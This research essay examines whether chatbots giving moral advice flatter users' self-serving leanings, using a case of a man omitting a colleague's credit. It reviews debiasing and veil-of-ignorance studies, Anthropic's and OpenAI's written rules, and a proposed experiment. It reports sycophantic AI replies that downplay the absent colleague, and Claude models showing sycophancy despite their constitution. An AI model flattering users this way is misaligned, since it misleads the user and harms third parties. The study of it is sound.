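The best evidence that this changes behaviour comes from *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). The study reused the lawsuit about the injured motorcyclist with 98 business students, who negotiated in pairs for up to 30 minutes. Every five minutes without a settlement added $5,000 to each side's simulated legal fees, and the outcome counted towards the students' course grades. Before negotiating, students in about half of the pairs read that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

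| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed to settle in one group and one in the other, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that, besides asking for a list, the experimenters told students that the two sides' answers typically differed by $20,000 and that large differences made settlement less likely. Students in a negotiation class could have taken this as a hint to compromise. But the list was probably important, because Babcock and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that merely telling people about the bias changed nothing. People expected the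 bias in their opponents and thought they were immune themselves.

Stark and Milyavsky gave similar instructions to some of 468 law students, each of whom represented one side of the same case. These are the amounts by which the motorcyclist's lawyers exceeded the driver's:

| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the judge's award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Own view of a fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

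Listing weaknesses removed the bias from students' predictions, though that bias was only marginally significant without the list. Listing them hardly changed what students considered fair, which is a problem for chatbots because the man is asking what is fair. An assistant might do better to turn his question into a prediction by asking how someone on another team would judge the omission. This suggestion is an inference from the table, and the experiment did not test it. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study of practising lawyers in which the technique failed on real cases, possibly because the lawyers had more invested in them.

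Listing weaknesses is one way of considering the opposite. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which studied views on capital punishment and impressions of personality, tested two ways of prompting people to do this. One was the question about reversed results, which removed bias about capital punishment, and the other was materials that made the opposite easier to notice. Both methods corrected bias more than telling people to be fair did, and the materials are closer to what a chatbot does when it mentions an overlooked fact.

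Polarization may be less of a problem than this research once suggested. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* points out that the 1979 experiment on capital punishment asked people only how much they thought their attitudes had changed. When later researchers measured attitudes before and after, people had not become more polarized. Considering the opposite has limited effects in other settings. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, it reduced some inflated ratings of suppliers by about a third of a standard deviation and made no clear difference to other ratings.

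The technique can also mislead people who were right. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that it may work by making people split the difference between two answers, or by making them less certain. If the colleague had done almost nothing, a list of points in her favour might persuade the man to give her credit she hadn't earned.

### Asking for facts before hearing the leaning

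In the earlier lawsuit experiment, people who read the facts before learning which side they were on were much less biased. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that this has little practical use, since anyone in a real accident already knows which side they are on. The same limit applies to the man, who already knows whose name he wants to leave off.

When a user asks about credit for work at his firm, a chatbot could first ask who did what and how the firm assigns credit, then give a provisional assessment before asking what he wants to do. If the assessment then changed, he could see whether a new fact or only his preference had changed it. A developer could also use one model to remove the user's preference from his message and another to assess the rest.

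This would mainly protect the chatbot's judgement, and there is weaker evidence that it would help the user. Among Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's advisers, this order mainly helped those who already wanted to be impartial. The man can also slant the facts, for example by writing that his colleague "helped out a bit at the start". Answering questions takes time, and someone who only wants the report proofread may reasonably find them irritating.

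### Stating the absent person's view

The sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mentioned the other person less often. An assistant could correct this by telling the man that his colleague might expect some credit for a month's work. It could also ask him what rule he would want if he didn't know which of the two he would be.

The second question comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in 1971 that fair principles for a society are those people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their place in that society. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned this into an exercise. Participants first said what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance of being each person affected by a decision. They then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma. A comparison group judged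 only the ordinary version.

One dilemma involved pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five in six chance of surviving if the man is pushed, and a one in six chance otherwise. People who had considered these odds were more likely to approve of pushing him.

Another choice involved real money. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) describes how Americans chose whether to give $200 to a charity that could cure two people of blindness in India or to a charity that could cure one person in the United States. Those who had done the exercise chose the Indian charity more often. The Ladders reports that the researchers carried out one randomly selected participant's decision. The money wasn't the participants' own, so the experiment shows a change in whom they helped but doesn't test what they would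 sacrifice.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether calculating the odds and imagining other people's positions would be enough without impartiality. Participants judged a driverless car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. The veil group imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger, while the comparison group imagined a nine in ten chance. The veil group was more willing to save the pedestrians. This suggests that impartiality matters, but the comparison group's odds may have led people to favour the passenger and exaggerated the difference.

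Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived first. These are the shares who approved in the larger of two preregistered experiments, counting all 1,778 people:

| Participant's age | No exercise | Veil exercise |
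|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 65% | 63% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 60% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 55% |

The paper emphasises a rise from 33% to 62% among the oldest group, but that figure excludes people who failed a comprehension check. Half of the 74 older people who did the exercise failed one. With everyone included, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups still shrank from 32 points to 8.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that such exercises bring in self-interest and attitudes to risk, so people's answers may not reflect impartial concern. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person for several did not hold more impartial views about matters such as giving to charity. This finding casts less doubt on the choice between charities than on the footbridge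 dilemma.

An assistant that describes the colleague's view may also get it wrong, because it has only the man's account. She may, for example, have asked him to leave her name off. The assistant should present her view as a possibility and suggest that he ask her. When a user describes an abusive partner, even a tentative defence of the partner could do harm.

### Asking questions instead of giving a verdict

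In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an *artificial moral advisor*. Users would tell it their moral principles, and it would gather relevant facts and recommend the option that best fit them. It would resemble Roderick Firth's *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge who is fully informed, impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but it would start from the user's own values. Giubilini and Savulescu argued that the advisor would strengthen people's autonomy by helping them act on what they believe.

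In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected that users of Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would have little moral thinking left to do once they had chosen their values. They proposed a *Socratic assistant* that would ask questions, check facts, clarify concepts, and point out gaps in the user's reasoning, but leave the decision to the user. If the man believed that people should get credit for their work, Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would tell him to name his colleague, while the Socratic assistant would ask him whether collecting data counts as work on the report.

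Yuxin Liu and colleagues replied in 2022 that the artificial moral advisor treats people's values as more stable than they are, and that people may not respond to its advice as its designers expect. Both proposals are also vulnerable to rationalization. The man could adopt a principle because it suits him, such as that authorship belongs to whoever writes the text, and a Socratic conversation might help him defend it. In Trouche and colleagues' experiments, writing down their reasons seldom led people to notice their mistakes.

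Neither proposal included a test on users. Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported in 2025 that people trusted artificial moral advisors less than human ones even when the advice was identical, but lower trust doesn't necessarily mean less influence. Krügel and colleagues had found that a verdict without reasons can shift moral judgements as much as one with reasons.

Research on retracted misinformation suggests that asking questions may not be enough. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, participants learned that a study they had read about was invented. Some then had to write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion, while others received three to consider. A follow-up paper, *Enhancing misinformation correction*, reports that supplying arguments and warning people about the bias both worked better than older techniques.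 But writing their own list seems to have helped the students in the lawsuit experiment, who, unlike these participants, had a personal interest in the answer. A sensible compromise would be to ask the man a question or two and then supply any important fact he left out. A verdict would still be appropriate if he asked for one and the facts were clear.

### Declining to write a justification

The note to the manager could protect the man's reputation while he takes credit for his colleague's work. If the chatbot doesn't write it, he has to defend the omission himself or reconsider it. The chatbot can still edit the report, explain the firm's rules on authorship and help him talk to his colleague.

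The evidence for this step is indirect. Miller and colleagues showed that some models resist such requests better than others, but did not show that this changes how people act. Leib and colleagues found that advice encouraging dishonesty led people to lie more, so withholding such advice should prevent some harm. But the man can easily write the note himself or ask another chatbot. If a refusal ends the conversation, he may never hear the points in his colleague's favour.

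Many justifications are legitimate. Suppose a user wants help explaining why he left a colleague who collected the data off a report's credits. If the firm lists only the people who wrote the final text, he is entitled to that help. One possible rule is for the assistant to write only what he could honestly send to the colleague as well. This would allow a note saying that she collected the data but that the firm credits only writers, but not a note implying that he collected it. Researchers would need to test whether users accept this distinction or stop using the assistant.

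### Developers' written rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage excessive reliance, and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It also warns against moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, and asks Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety* reports that the company says it is "less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing" than in ethical conduct in particular situations.

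OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including "Don't be sycophantic", an instruction to assume an objective point of view, and a guideline to "highlight possible misalignments". Under that guideline, the model should briefly mention when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, and then respect the user's decision. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes balancing users' autonomy with precautions against harm.

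Both companies' rules discourage the affirming reply, and Anthropic's also discourage lecturing someone who only wanted proofreading. The man did ask whether the omission was fair, so an honest answer wouldn't be moralising. The rules give less guidance on how hard to press him. Models also don't always follow the rules. Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships two or three months after publishing the constitution.

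### Objections to steering users

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Mentioning the colleague isn't paternalistic in that sense, because the credit matters to her as well. But an assistant that comments on every decision would be intrusive even if it were usually right. The assistant could instead raise a concern once and leave the man to decide, saying more only if someone else stood to lose a lot.

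A harder problem is whose ethics the assistant should apply. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could choose an assistant's principles impartially. Participants played a game in which they harvested trees for real money, some from much better positions than others. They decided whether an AI helper should assist the worst-off players or maximise the total harvest. Those who didn't yet know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did.

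In one experiment, participants later received new positions, and some who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have gained from the other principle. Among these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their original principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The veil had no significant effect when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B".

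This is encouraging for rules about dividing resources, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should tell the man. The veil doesn't always favour the same principle. In the charity experiment it led people to help more patients, but in the game it led them to accept a smaller total harvest to help the worst-off. An assistant could state the principle it is applying and mention a reasonable alternative.

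Pressure towards generosity also affects users who are in the right. Suppose that 1,000 people want to leave a colleague's name off a report, and 700 of them have good grounds. If an assistant persuades 10% of each group to add the name, 30 colleagues receive credit they earned and 70 receive credit they didn't. An assistant therefore has good reason to ask for facts before raising objections, so that it can tell the two groups apart.

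Finally, companies may lose users if their assistants disagree too often. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred affirming replies, while Conlon and Schwardmann's did not want additional sycophancy. In the second experiment, people who talked to the ordinary AI became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks without a correct answer. An assistant can apparently move people away from their initial leaning and still leave them satisfied. It may be harder to satisfy people after telling them they are being unfair.

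### A test of conduct and excuses

A good evaluation would begin with pairs of prompts that give an assistant the same facts about the report, one from a user who leans towards naming the colleague and one from a user who leans towards leaving her out. If the assistant mentions her month of work to 90% of the first group but only 50% of the second, the users' leanings have changed the rate by 40 percentage points. An impartial assistant would mention her work almost equally often to both groups.

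The researchers would then need people to make real choices. Participants could work in pairs on a paid task. One of them would then submit the result and decide whether to credit the other, and giving credit would mean sharing a bonus. The researchers would know who deserved credit because they would assign some partners a full share of the work and others almost none.

Before deciding, the person submitting the work would state a leaning. These statements are informative even when nobody pays for accuracy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, they significantly predicted the choices of people who had no chat in 29 of 30 tasks. Chance would then determine whether participants decided alone, talked to an ordinary assistant or talked to a redesigned one. These invented results show how the researchers could interpret the choices:

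| Result | Credited a partner who did her share | Credited a partner who did almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 30% |
| AI improves conduct | 70% | 30% |
| AI makes everyone more generous | 70% | 40% |
| AI encourages selfishness | 50% | 30% |

An assistant could also supply excuses without changing these percentages. To detect this, researchers would ask participants to rate their guilt and explain their decisions, then have strangers judge the explanations without knowing who had used AI. In each group, the researchers should calculate the share of people with a deserving partner who both withheld credit and convinced a stranger. If they looked only at people who withheld credit, an assistant that persuaded the less determined ones to share would change who was left to compare. It could then seem to have made excuses better or worse when it had not.

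The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in the second row, where the AI raises deserved credit by 10 points and leaves undeserved credit unchanged, the number of decision-makers needed in each of the four groups is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.21) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 680.

The decimals in the second bracket measure the chance variation expected in each group. Comparing one assistant with no AI would therefore take about 2,700 decision-makers, plus their partners, and each further assistant would add about 1,360. Participants should write their own opening messages, because a neutral message from the researchers would remove much of the slant that real users introduce.

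Researchers could test advice on people who have already acted by letting some participants talk to the assistant only after they submit the work without their partner's name, and then giving them a chance to correct it. Researchers should also add the design steps one at a time, because an assistant that asks questions, states the partner's view and refuses to write excuses might improve conduct through only one of these steps, while the others just annoy people.
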